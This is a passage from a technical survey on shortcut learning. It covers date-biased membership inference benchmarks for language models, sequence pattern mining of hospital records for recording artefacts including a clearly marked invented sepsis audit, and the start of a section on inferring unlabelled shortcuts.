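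Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful reward correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on which answers the language model tends to write, which a fixed set doesn't show. They recommend training a language model with the corrected reward, then measuring the quality of its answers along with their length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to certify success. Their recommended test still requires deciding beforehand which features are spurious, and preference data alone can't fully settle that.

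## Publication dates in tests of what a language model was trained on

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Few developers of large language models disclose that data, so a writer might use membership inference to support a copyright claim, and a researcher might use it to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. To test a method, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). In several widely used benchmarks, the members came from before a certain date and the non-members from after it, so a method could score well just by detecting how old a text was.

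### How the methods work

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the training texts, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may be one of them. The simplest method computes the average loss,

L(*x*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *N* is the number of tokens, and calls the text a member if the loss is below some threshold. Researchers call such methods attacks because they can expose private data.

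Plain or repetitive text has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it, and other attacks are meant to correct for this. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib. Another subtracts the loss of a second "reference" model. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log probability of only the 20% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, on the theory that a text outside the training data usually contains a few very improbable words.

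### A benchmark divided by date

To test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events. The non-members came from 394 pages created after 1 January 2023, and the members from 394 pages created before 2017. They considered the cutoff a strength, since a model released before 2023 can't have trained on an account of a later event. Min-K% averaged an AUROC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the plain loss.

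The labels are indeed reliable, but the dates that guarantee them also appear in the texts. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and that 90% of the non-members and 5% of the members mention a year after the cutoff. (An old article can do so if it describes a planned event.)

| | Mentions a later year | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 950 |
| Non-members | 900 | 100 |

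A rule that labels a text "non-member" if it contains a later year, and "member" otherwise, classifies 950 members and 900 non-members correctly. Its accuracy is 92.5% without using a language model.

The rule doesn't help with disputed cases, which concern older texts, such as a 2015 novel that a developer may or may not have used. Nobody needs a test for a text written after the model's release, because the model can't have trained on it. Suppose all 2,000 texts come from before the cutoff and 5% of each group mention a later year. The rule then classifies 950 of the 1,000 members correctly but only 50 of the 1,000 non-members, an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

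### The same attacks without the gap

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how much the gap matters. They used the Pile, a public text collection with a randomly chosen test portion, and the Pythia models, which were trained on the rest. They ran five attacks on texts from seven sources, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each. No attack reached an AUROC of 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub.

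They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The members still came from the Pile, whose copy of Wikipedia dates from before March 2020. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

| Attack | Random split | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss minus that of a reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
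| Loss divided by zlib size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Loss compared with slightly altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |

For arXiv papers, scores generally rose as the non-members became more recent. Duan and colleagues attribute this to how much wording the non-members share with the training data. On average, 39.3% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member from the random split also occurred in the training data (the paper elsewhere gives 32.5%), compared with 13.9% for the recent articles. Unfamiliar wording can raise the scores even when the period stays the same. When they kept only the non-members from the random split that shared at most 20% of their sequences with the training data, the AUROC of the loss attack rose from 0.516 to 0.666.

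The team couldn't reproduce the earlier benchmarks exactly, so it left open whether dates fully explained the earlier success. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They took the WikiMIA set-up and replaced the members with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's held-out data, on which the Pythia models had never trained:

| Supposed members | Non-members | AUROC of Min-K% |
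|---|---|---|
| Old articles, used in training | Articles from after the cutoff | about 0.7 |
| Old articles, not used in training | Articles from after the cutoff | 0.7 |
| Old articles, used in training | Old articles, not used in training | about 0.5 |

The middle row includes no members, so an attack that detected membership should have scored 0.5 there. The figures are rough, because the AUROC of Min-K% varied between 0.4 and 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile. Still, together with Duan's results, they are good evidence that the attack responded to the period a text came from and hardly at all to whether the text was in the training data.

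### Classifiers that never query the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight benchmarks in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Their "blind" classifiers are partial-input baselines that receive the text but have no access to the language model. They used three simple kinds:

- *Date extraction* finds every date in a text by its format and answers "member" if the latest one falls before a threshold. It goes wrong when a recent text mentions only old dates.
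- A *bag-of-words* classifier receives the words in a text without their order. It learns from 80% of the labelled texts which words indicate a member, and the team then scores it on the other 20%.
- *Greedy selection* searches part of the data for short sequences that are much more common in members than in non-members. It answers "member" if a new text contains any of them.

The table gives the scores of the best published attack and the best blind classifier on each benchmark. Some scores are AUROCs. The others are the share of members found at a threshold that wrongly accepts only 1% or 5% of non-members, so guessing would score 1% or 5%.

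| Benchmark | Measure | Published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | found at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | found at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | found at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | found at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
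| Project Gutenberg (old books) | found at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, date extraction alone found 52.3% of the members, more than the best attack did. For the fifth benchmark, the team read the years in the papers' citation codes and classified a paper as a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6% of the members with no false alarms.

The bias in LAION-MI came from translation, not from dates. The non-members' captions had been translated into English by machine, and the translation program rarely or never produced the Cyrillic letters or non-breaking spaces that sometimes appeared in the members' captions.

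The comparison is sometimes less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. The bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled members and non-members, while an attack such as Min-K% needs labelled examples only to set a threshold. Three of the margins are tiny. On BookMIA, the blind AUROC fell to 0.803, below that of the published attack, when the team ensured that no author's books appeared in both the training and the test data, so part of the original score came from recognising authors. The much stronger results for WikiMIA, LAION-MI and Project Gutenberg show that the labels were easy to guess from the text. The swap by Maini and colleagues provides separate evidence that an attack was exploiting this.

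The flaw also affects conclusions about real models. Shi and colleagues set a threshold for Min-K% using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. They then applied it to excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in a collection called Books3. For nearly 90% of the books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts as part of GPT-3's training data. All 100 books came out before 2023, so a threshold that separates older prose from newer prose would flag them whether or not GPT-3 had trained on them. GPT-3 may have trained on these books, but this test is weak evidence that it did.

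Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reported in their review, *SoK*, that at least ten new attacks had relied on benchmarks of this kind by late 2024. The review was released in the same week as the paper by Das and colleagues.

### Matching by date

Choosing members and non-members from the same publication period may not remove date differences, because a text can have more than one date. The Project Gutenberg benchmark used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the members had joined the online library before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards. In the meantime, the library had changed the standard text at the start of each file, including a web link whose ending went from ".htm" to ".html". Without such formatting, Das and colleagues still identified 16.6% of the members at a 1% false-alarm rate. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book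 and still reached an AUROC of 0.89. The books added later contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

Removing explicit dates doesn't remove changes in topic. One benchmark uses only paper abstracts, which rarely mention a year. A bag-of-words classifier still had an AUROC of 0.60, helped by words such as "github" that had become more common.

A narrower window of publication dates works better. Meeus and colleagues compared papers from the last month before a model's cutoff with papers from the following month and got a blind AUROC of only 0.53, versus 0.69 for an earlier benchmark with a wider gap. Attacks on the model then did little better than chance. Papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference whose deadline fell that month. The method requires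 a known cutoff and a source that publishes a great deal every month, so it would suit news articles better than crime novels. It tests only texts from just before the cutoff.

### Random splits and blind baselines

The cleanest remedy is to set aside a random part of the data before training. On seven sources from the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to chance. But the developer has to plan the split and publish it, and few do. The Pile is also too small to train a leading model. Das and colleagues recommend two larger collections, DataComp and DataComp-LM, whose creators trained models on random subsets. Most of those models were trained on only a filtered part of their subset, so researchers have to apply the same filter to the non-members.

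Random splits of web text also produce many non-members that consist largely of wording from the training data, because quotations and stock phrases recur so often. Filtering out these non-members can again make it possible to tell members from non-members without using the model. A strict filter, which removed any text that shared more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data, raised the blind AUROC from about 0.5 to 0.73 for arXiv and 0.78 for medical papers. A looser filter left it near 0.5 for every source except GitHub.

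If no random split exists, researchers can at least report the score of a blind classifier and require an attack to beat it. This takes little work, but it doesn't fix a badly biased benchmark. When the blind AUROC is 0.99, as Meeus and colleagues found for WikiMIA, even an excellent attack can barely score higher. As with any partial-input baseline, a low blind score doesn't prove that the benchmark is unbiased.

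Developers can also add artificial sequences to the training data and hold back others from the same generator for comparison. One team did this with CroissantLLM, a small French and English model. The best attack had an AUROC of 0.70 for sequences repeated 1,000 times and 0.58 for those repeated ten times, compared with 0.54 for a blind classifier. Such sequences are deliberately unusual, so these results may not carry over to ordinary text.

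Maini and colleagues propose testing a whole collection instead of a single text. An author supplies published texts and unpublished ones, such as drafts, and a statistical test combines the scores of many attacks to see whether the two groups differ. With 1,000 texts, the test distinguished training data from held-out data for every part of the Pile, although only at a lenient significance level (p < 0.1), and raised no false alarms. The held-out data came from a random split, but an author's drafts may differ from the finished work for reasons unrelated to training, which could produce a false positive.

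### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Later work has confirmed that the date-based benchmarks are biased but has qualified the near-random results on the Pile. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used LiRA, an attack that takes a lot of compute because it requires training reference models, and easily beat chance on pre-trained language models. The poor results of 2024 therefore reflect the use of attacks that need little enough compute for most people to run, and don't prove that training leaves no trace.

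The most carefully matched benchmark so far is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), which comes from a different group than WikiMIA. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. Its non-members come from the same sources as the training data, excluding texts with too much overlap. To match them, an algorithm searched the training data for the same number of members, with almost the same total length and similar word frequencies. For the three of nine sources whose texts had timestamps, it also matched the average and spread of the dates.

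Blind classifiers scored within 0.02 of 0.50 on every source. This is weaker evidence that members and non-members are alike than it seems, because the team had selected the members to match the non-members' word frequencies, and the classifier works from word counts. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUROC of 0.68. Among those that needed no labelled examples, the old zlib method did best, scoring 0.59 on data from the first stage of training. Purpose-built sets of mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. The eight most effective attacks averaged 0.86 on them and 0.59 on other texts, which suggests that such attacks could help determine whether a model has seen a mathematics test.

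The OLMo-Detect team also built a version with randomly chosen members, matched only in number and length. The mismatch changed AUROCs by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it raised the loss attack's score by 0.29 and lowered the zlib attack's by 0.31. A biased benchmark can therefore make an attack look worse than it is. The 2024 critiques focused on inflated scores and largely overlooked this possibility.

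The same problem has appeared in tests of models that process images as well as text. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) warns that the two groups of images often come from different periods or sources, and responds by training a new model entirely on public data. Outsiders who want to study a commercial model can't do that. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) still uses WikiMIA and a newer edition, WikiMIA-24, because they are among the few benchmarks that work for OpenAI's closed models. The paper acknowledges the bias in the original and says the newer edition probably shares it, since only the cutoff date has changed.

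## Mining event sequences for recording artefacts

Some of the shortcuts described so far depend on timing or order, such as the interval between two blood tests or the position of a picture in an EEG session. *Sequence pattern mining* searches for ordered sets of events that recur across many records, such as "A, later B". In principle, it could list suspicious orderings automatically, much as BiasSeeker lists suspicious header fields. Researchers have used it on hospital records mainly to improve diagnosis and prediction, and apparently no one has published a test of how well it detects shortcuts.

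### Support, order and gaps

*A novel methodological framework for the analysis of health trajectories* (2024) gives the usual definitions. A sequence is a *subsequence* of a record if the record contains the same events in the same order, with or without other events in between. The *support* of a sequence is the number of records that contain it, and a sequence is *frequent* if its support reaches a threshold the analyst chooses. *Targeted Mining of Time-Interval Related Patterns* (2025) points out that "A, later B" and "B, later A" are different patterns.

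Here are four short hospital records:

| Patient | Events in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | blood test, scan, discharge |
| 2 | blood test, discharge, scan |
| 3 | scan, blood test, discharge |
| 4 | blood test, scan |

"Blood test, later scan" has a support of 3 (patients 1, 2 and 4), while "scan, later blood test" has a support of 1.

Analysts often limit the time between events, because two events ten years apart are probably not closely related. In *An Efficient Pattern Mining Approach for Event Detection in Multivariate Temporal Data*, Batal, Cooper and colleagues (2022) set a maximum gap *g* between consecutive events. They also require the last event to be recent, since a patient's latest measurements are usually the most informative about their present health. An auditor might not want this recency rule, because an artefact can arise as early as admission.

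### How the search works

With 1,000 kinds of event, there are a million possible ordered pairs and a billion triples, so a program can't count them all. It can skip some because a sequence can't have more support than any of its parts. If "scan, later discharge" is rare, every longer sequence that contains it is at least as rare. Three classic algorithms use this rule in different ways. Suppose the threshold for the records above is three patients.

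- *GSP* works level by level. It first counts single events, then combines the frequent ones into candidate pairs and reads the records again to count those. "Blood test, later scan" and "blood test, later discharge" reach the threshold. "Scan, later discharge" has a support of only 2, so GSP discards the triple "blood test, scan, discharge" without counting it.
- *SPADE* reads the records once and stores a list of patients and positions for each event. The blood test is at position 1 for patients 1, 2 and 4, and at position 2 for patient 3. To count "blood test, later scan", SPADE compares this list with the one for scans and keeps the patients whose scan has the higher position.
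- *PrefixSpan* picks a frequent beginning and keeps only what follows it. After "blood test", the remainders are "scan, discharge", "discharge, scan", "discharge" and "scan". Scans and discharges each appear in three of them, which gives both frequent pairs. PrefixSpan then repeats the search within the remainders.

All three find the same patterns with the same settings, but they differ in speed and memory use. In *A Temporal Pattern Mining Approach for Classifying Electronic Health Record Data* (Batal, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2012), storing a list of patients for each pattern made a level-by-level search more than six times as fast.

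With a maximum gap between events, a sequence can be more common than some of its parts. If A, B and C happen on days 1, 5 and 9 and the maximum gap is five days, the record contains "A, B, C" but not "A, later C". A program with a gap limit can therefore discard a sequence only when a part made of consecutive events in that sequence is rare.

### Pairing every event with every later one

*Transitive sequential pattern mining* (tSPM) is the version that researchers have tested most on hospital records as a source of inputs for predictive models. Estiri, Strasser and colleagues (2020), in *Transitive Sequencing Medical Records for Mining Predictive and Interpretable Temporal Representations*, applied it to diagnosis codes and prescriptions in four steps:

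1. Sort each patient's events by date, keeping only the first record of each kind.
2. Pair each event with every later one. If two events have the same date, count the pair in both orders.
3. Discard pairs that occur in fewer than 1% of patients.
4. Rank the remaining pairs by their mutual information with the label and keep the highest.

A patient with *n* events on different dates has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each event pairs with every later one. A patient with 400 events has 79,800 pairs, and 5,000 such patients have 399 million, though many patients share the same pairs. Estiri and colleagues started with 45,767 different codes and found about 137.7 million different pairs, of which 1.35 million passed the 1% threshold. They kept the 3,000 with the most mutual information, then used a random forest to pick the best 200.

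Later descriptions of the fourth step refer to *joint mutual information*, which scores a new pair X together with a pair S that the program has already chosen:

I(X, S; Y).

This is the information that X and S together provide about the label Y. If X and S occur in exactly the same patients, X adds no information to S, so the ranking favours pairs that complement each other over near copies.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *transitive sequential pattern mining (tSPM)* (2022) uses only pairs of events and only the first record of each event, and it selects pairs by how informative they are about the label instead of how common they are. These differences from conventional mining matter more than the one behind the word "transitive". The paper says that, from the record A, B, C, conventional mining finds "A, later B" and "B, later C", while tSPM also finds "A, later C". This is true only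 of methods that require the events to be adjacent, since "A, later C" is also a subsequence under the usual definition.

Estiri and colleagues give two reasons for using only first records. Hospital software copies a diagnosis from one visit to the next, so only the first entry can mark its start. They also regard the exact timing of the repeats as an implementation detail of the clinical system, not as evidence about the patient. This makes sense for diagnosis, but an audit for recording artefacts looks for such details. If it kept only first records, it would miss a shortcut based on how often staff repeated a test.

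A faster version, tSPM+, can keep the repeats. Hügel, Sax and colleagues (2023) describe it in *tSPM+; a high-performance algorithm for mining transitive sequential patterns from clinical data*. They rewrote the program in C++ and added the time between the two events in each pair, measured in days by default. The program replaces event names with numbers and processes many patients in parallel. For 4,985 patients with an average of 471 entries each, pairing took 14 seconds instead of three and a half hours. Pairing events and removing rare pairs took about a minute in total, instead of more than five hours. An auditor would need to change the unit to minutes, because many hospital routines happen within a day.

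Keeping repeats also creates misleading pairs. Hügel, Schäfer and colleagues found in *Temporal Characterization and Visualization of Revolving Therapy-Events in Lung Cancer Patients* that the program paired a cancer therapy with the outcome of a later therapy. They added numbered events, such as "therapy 1" and "therapy 1, disease progressed", to link each therapy to its own outcome. They had to design these events by hand and say the work must be redone for each dataset. In an audit, the program could pair a billing code from one visit with a blood test from the next. To prevent this, the auditor should number the visits or limit the gap allowed between paired events.

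### What the studies tested

Estiri and colleagues used tSPM to identify patients with heart failure. All 6,857 patients in the starting group had at least one heart failure code, but such codes can be wrong. A nurse had read the notes of 56 patients to establish whether they really had the disease, and these patients formed the test set. An algorithm supplied approximate labels for the training set. The table shows the median AUROC, averaged over four kinds of classifier:

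| Data used | Codes without order | Ordered pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Only entries before the first heart failure code | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The gain in the second row is substantial, but the test set has only 56 patients. At that size, an AUROC of about 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.06 even if half the patients have the disease, so the difference of 0.03 in the first row could easily be chance. Later work in the same biobank is more convincing, because ordered sequences improved classification for all ten diagnoses tested.

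These studies tested diagnosis rather than shortcut detection. Because the training and test patients in the heart failure study came from the same biobank, a pair that reflected local hospital routine would have counted as a success. Physicians found it hard to explain why two of the selected pairs, "docusate, later propofol" and "gout, later encounter for immunisation", should help predict heart failure. Estiri and colleagues suggest that gout and vaccination visits share risk factors with heart failure, and that obscure pairs could point to unknown clinical relationships. The pairs could also reflect patterns of care. Docusate is a laxative that hospitals often give to inpatients and propofol is an anaesthetic, so that pair may indicate a hospital stay with an operation. The study didn't test either explanation.

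Later applications have also aimed at prediction. *Individualized prediction of COVID-19 adverse outcomes with MLHO* used tSPM pairs as inputs. *Sequential pattern transformer (SPT)*, from 2026, trains a neural network on frequent sequences of diagnoses to predict how type 2 diabetes will progress. Its first prediction was right 41.2% of the time, compared with 31.7% for an LSTM. The paper describes the restriction to frequent sequences as a way to remove noise, but this restriction can't be relied on to remove recording artefacts, because a routine that affects most patients also produces frequent sequences.

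### A proposed audit

The following audit is a proposal, and all its records and figures are invented. A hospital has a model that uses the first day's record to predict whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The auditor tags each kind of event as administrative or clinical. Admissions and billing codes are administrative, while fevers and results for lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect sepsis, are clinical. Here are six of the records:

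| Patient | Sepsis | Admission | Fever noted | First billing code | Lactate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 09:00 | 09:20 | 09:40 | 10:30 |
| 2 | yes | 13:00 | 13:15 | 13:10 | 14:05 |
| 3 | yes | 20:00 | 20:15 | 20:50 | 21:20 |
| 4 | no | 08:00 | 08:40 | 17:00 | 09:30 |
| 5 | no | 11:00 | 12:30 | 17:00 | 11:50 |
| 6 | no | 15:00 | 15:20 | 17:00 | 16:10 |

Every patient has the same four events, so a list without order or times can't distinguish one patient from another. Each record contains six ordered pairs, making 36 in total, of which nine are distinct. "Fever, later lactate result" occurs in all three sepsis patients and two of the others, which makes it a weak clue. "Billing code, later lactate result" occurs in all three sepsis patients, always within an hour, and in none of the others.

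The billing office can explain the pattern. When a doctor suspects sepsis and starts the emergency protocol, a clerk opens a billing code immediately. For other patients, the clerks enter the codes at five o'clock. The order of the two events therefore reveals whether the doctor suspected sepsis.

Six patients are far too few to establish a pattern. There are 20 ways to choose which three of them have sepsis, and for two of these, some pair matches the labels perfectly. (The second is the reverse case, in which "lactate result, later billing code" identifies the sepsis patients.) A perfect match would therefore arise by chance 10% of the time. The auditor turns to the full dataset and to other sites and periods:

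| Records | Sepsis among patients with the pattern | Sepsis among patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, 2024 | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 3,600 (5%) |
| Hospital A, 2025, after a change of billing software | 400 of 3,800 (10.5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Hospital B, which bills after discharge | no patients | 420 of 4,000 (10.5%) |

In 2025, the new billing software opens a code for nearly everyone on arrival, and the pattern no longer predicts sepsis. A change of software should not make a sign of the disease itself disappear, so this is good evidence that the pattern comes from the recording process. The auditor should still check that nothing else changed at the same time, such as the rules for diagnosing sepsis.

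The next step is an occlusion test on the model. For each patient, the auditor replaces the interval between the billing code and the lactate result with that of another randomly chosen patient, skipping any choice that produces an impossible record. This breaks the link between the interval and sepsis but keeps the usual mix of intervals. It works better than moving every billing code to five o'clock, which would give patient 3 a code three hours before arriving. If the replacement lowers the model's AUROC much more than shuffling another interval does, such as the one between admission and fever, the model probably depends on the pattern.

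Whether that is a mistake depends on the model's purpose, as with the hour of a blood test. The pattern could help estimate next week's demand for beds at hospital A, but not warn doctors about sepsis they have overlooked.

An auditor can shorten the search by mining only pairs that include an administrative event. *Guided Exploration of Sequential Rules* (2026) describes this kind of targeted mining and gives the example of a bank that searches its server data only for patterns involving one port. If 50 of 2,000 kinds of event are administrative, about 197,000 of the nearly 4 million possible ordered pairs, or 5%, include at least one of them. However, this search misses artefacts made up only of clinical events. A blood test is a clinical event, but Agniel and colleagues found that its hour and repetition can reflect hospital routine. Docusate and propofol are also clinical.

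A fair first test of the whole method would be to plant a shortcut. Researchers could shift the billing times in a copy of the records so that the times weakly predict the label, then check whether the audit finds this shortcut, how strong it has to be to be detected, and how many harmless patterns rank above it.

### Timing errors and batch entry

The order of events is less sensitive to small timing errors than their exact times are. If a clock is five minutes fast, "billing code, later lactate result" is still correct for patient 1, because the two events are 50 minutes apart. The order of patient 2's code and fever would be less reliable, because they are only five minutes apart.

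More elaborate patterns lose this advantage. Many methods treat a fever or a course of medication as an interval with a start and an end. A standard scheme distinguishes 13 relations between two intervals, such as "overlaps", "starts" and "equals". Several of these differ only in whether two end points coincide exactly. In imprecise hospital data, these distinctions would split one clinical situation among many patterns, each with less support. Batal and colleagues therefore use only two relations, "before" and "co-occurs".

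Batch entry does more damage because it can destroy the order of events. If a nurse enters a whole shift's observations at seven o'clock and the software stores only the time of entry, every observation has the same time, and tSPM counts each pair in both orders. An auditor can look for these reversed pairs. When a program keeps only the first record of each event, a patient can have both "A, later B" and "B, later A" only if the two dates are identical. Many such patients would suggest batch entry, or dates without a time of day. Software that adds a few milliseconds to each entry would hide the tie and create an order that depends on the layout of the form.

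### False finds among millions of candidates

In *Experiences with mining temporal event sequences from electronic medical records*, Patnaik, Butler and colleagues studied more than 1.6 million patient histories and found that even a list of only the frequent sequences was very hard to analyse. Statistical tests alone don't solve this, because about 13,500 of the 1.35 million pairs in the heart failure study would pass a test at the 1% level even if none had anything to do with the disease.

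The strictest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, as Gardner and colleagues did for words. For 1.35 million pairs, it would require a p-value below about 7 in a billion, which many real patterns would fail. A common alternative controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false finds among the patterns that pass. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* for which

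p₍ₖ₎ ≤ *k*α / *m*,

and keeps the first *k* patterns. With α = 0.01, about 1% of them should be false on average.

Even after this correction, Batal and colleagues had 1,842 significant patterns in their 2012 study of 440 heart surgery patients. They wanted to predict the risk of a dangerous reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Very low platelet counts are a warning sign of this reaction. If very low platelets predict the reaction, so does "normal potassium, later very low platelets", because the patients with that pattern are more or less a random sample of those with very low platelets. The potassium adds nothing to the prediction, but the correlation is real, so a correction for chance doesn't remove the pattern.

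Their solution is to keep only *minimal predictive patterns*, which predict the label significantly better than any of their parts. Suppose a pattern occurs in *N* patients, of whom *N*ᵧ have the label, and θ is the highest share with the label among patients who have any one part of the pattern. The p-value is

P(*X* ≥ *N*ᵧ), where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *N* trials and probability θ.

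For example, suppose 60% of patients with a high lactate result have sepsis, and no other part of the pattern "billing code, later high lactate" has a higher rate. If the full pattern occurs in 100 patients and 62 have sepsis, the p-value is 0.38, so the billing code adds nothing worth investigating. If 75 have sepsis, the p-value is about 0.001, so the pattern is kept.

At a support threshold of 5%, this method kept about one frequent pattern in a hundred. A classifier using the minimal patterns was 85.7% accurate, compared with 80.7% using all frequent patterns and 78.4% using only the latest values of each measurement.

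The test compares "A, later B" with A and B separately, but not with "A and B in either order", so it doesn't establish whether the order matters, which an auditor needs to know to identify timing artefacts. If 40% of patients with A have sepsis, 40% of those with B do, and 70% of those with both do regardless of order, "A, later B" can still pass the test. An auditor should therefore also compare "A, later B" with "B, later A".

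A *permutation test* is another way to handle the number of candidates. The auditor shuffles the labels among the patients, repeats the entire search and records the best pattern's score, perhaps 1,000 times. A pattern found with the original labels counts as significant at the 1% level only if it beats the best score in at least 99% of the shuffled datasets. Because each round repeats the full search, the test accounts for how many patterns there are and how much they overlap. The calculation with six patients and 20 possible sets of labels was a small version of this test.

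The result depends on how the auditor shuffles. Shuffling across all hospitals treats patients as independent, although patients at the same hospital share routines and disease rates. Shuffling only within each hospital avoids this problem, but can't detect a pattern that predicts the label merely because it identifies the hospital. An auditor who suspects such patterns needs data from many hospitals in order to compare whole hospitals rather than individual patients.

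### Disease or workflow

A pattern that passes all these tests can still reflect either the disease or the way people recorded it, and the heparin study shows how hard it can be to tell which. The 220 patients "at risk" were those for whom a doctor had ordered a particular antibody test. Batal and colleagues considered the order a good substitute for the risk because doctors request the test when they suspect the reaction, but this makes the label a product of hospital workflow.

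The strongest patterns included very low platelets, both on their own and after heparin treatment. The team notes that these patterns agree with the guidelines for detecting the reaction. They would agree if the patterns describe the disease, but also if doctors followed the guidelines when they ordered the test. Telling the two explanations apart would require a later diagnosis for each patient. The records of at-risk patients also stop when the doctor ordered the test, while the other patients' records stop at a random moment. The groups may therefore differ in how long after surgery their records end, and some patterns may reflect that difference.

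Pattern mining also requires distinct events. It suits hospital records and perhaps packet headers, but users would first have to convert slow drift in an EEG signal or a scanner's contrast into categories such as "rising" or "high". Users of tSPM+ likewise have to divide measurements such as weight into ranges. The choice of ranges can hide an artefact before the search begins.

### Checks made for faulty records

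Some tools look for faults in the records without using the label. Process mining reconstructs how an organisation works from the event logs that its software keeps. Researchers have catalogued typical faults in these logs as *event-log imperfection patterns*. In one, called form-based event capture, a user fills in a form and the software stamps every item with the time the user pressed "save". In another, called inadvertent time travel, someone working just after midnight enters the right time with the previous day's date, so the event appears 24 hours too early.

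A program can check for these faults by searching for groups of events that repeatedly share the same time, or for events in an impossible order, such as a test result before the patient's admission. It can also flag future dates, and departments that record times to the minute when others record them to the second. These checks would catch many of the errors that Goodwin and colleagues describe.

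A fault becomes a possible shortcut when it's more common with one label than another. If batch entry affects 20% of sepsis patients' records and 5% of other patients' records, a model could use it to predict sepsis. An auditor could therefore run the checks first, add each fault to the records as a separate event, and include these events in the pattern search. The sequence "admission, later batch entry" would then be one of the candidate patterns.

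Other tools, such as the R package EHRtemporalVariability, track changes in coding over time. The package calculates how often each code occurs in each month and measures how much the months differ. Its plots place months with similar coding close together, so a sudden change in practice separates the months before it from those after.

American hospitals made such a change in October 2015, when they switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes. If analysts don't translate the old codes into the new ones, the sequence "old code, later new code" indicates that a patient received care both before and after the switch. The reverse order should hardly ever occur. A sequence-mining algorithm would find the old-to-new pattern in many records, and the pattern would predict any label that became more or less common over the same years. Counting the codes by month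 would reveal the cause.

### Exact search in text

Text is also a sequence, and the usual patterns in language model training data are *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The data can contain trillions of tokens, so reading all of it for every query would take too long. Tools such as infini-gram instead prepare an index called a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

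All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list. To count them, the program finds the first and last entries that begin with the phrase. Each search halves the remaining part of the list at each step, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. If the phrase occupies entries 5,001 to 5,900, it occurs 900 times. The method works for phrases of any length and doesn't need a list of frequent phrases in advance.

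Exact search is useful for checking a suspicion. In the Project Gutenberg benchmark, for instance, a researcher could count the ".htm" and ".html" versions of the library's web link among the members and the non-members to see whether the version predicts membership. The researcher should count books rather than occurrences, because otherwise one file that repeats a phrase 1,000 times would count as 1,000 pieces of evidence.

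A person or another method, such as the greedy selection that Das and colleagues used, still has to propose the phrase. Exact search also misses variants, so a search for "mediæval" won't find "mediaeval". An index of the text alone shows how common a phrase is, but not whether it predicts anything. For that, the researcher needs each document's label, and preferably its date and source.

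## Detecting shortcuts when nobody has labelled them

Many remedies for shortcuts require shortcut labels, which most datasets lack, so several methods try to infer the labels from a model's behaviour. Each method must make an assumption about how shortcuts differ from real signals, because the inputs and task labels alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

### Two explanations for the same data

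Suppose an insurer wants a model to predict how its clerks will decide new claims. The insurer has 800 old files, half of them approved. Some files mention an injury, and some have a red stamp. A feature "fits" the decision if an approved file has it or a rejected file lacks it. Mentioning an injury fits the decision in 600 files (75%), and the stamp fits in 680 (85%).

In one possible history, clerks approve most claims that involve an injury and stamp most approved files afterwards. A new claim has no stamp yet, so the stamp is the shortcut. In another, a manager stamps some files first, clerks approve most of the stamped claims, and they then add a note about an injury to most approved files. In that case, the injury is the shortcut. Both histories can produce the same 800 files. The numbers below adapt an example by Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, to two offices with 400 files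 each:

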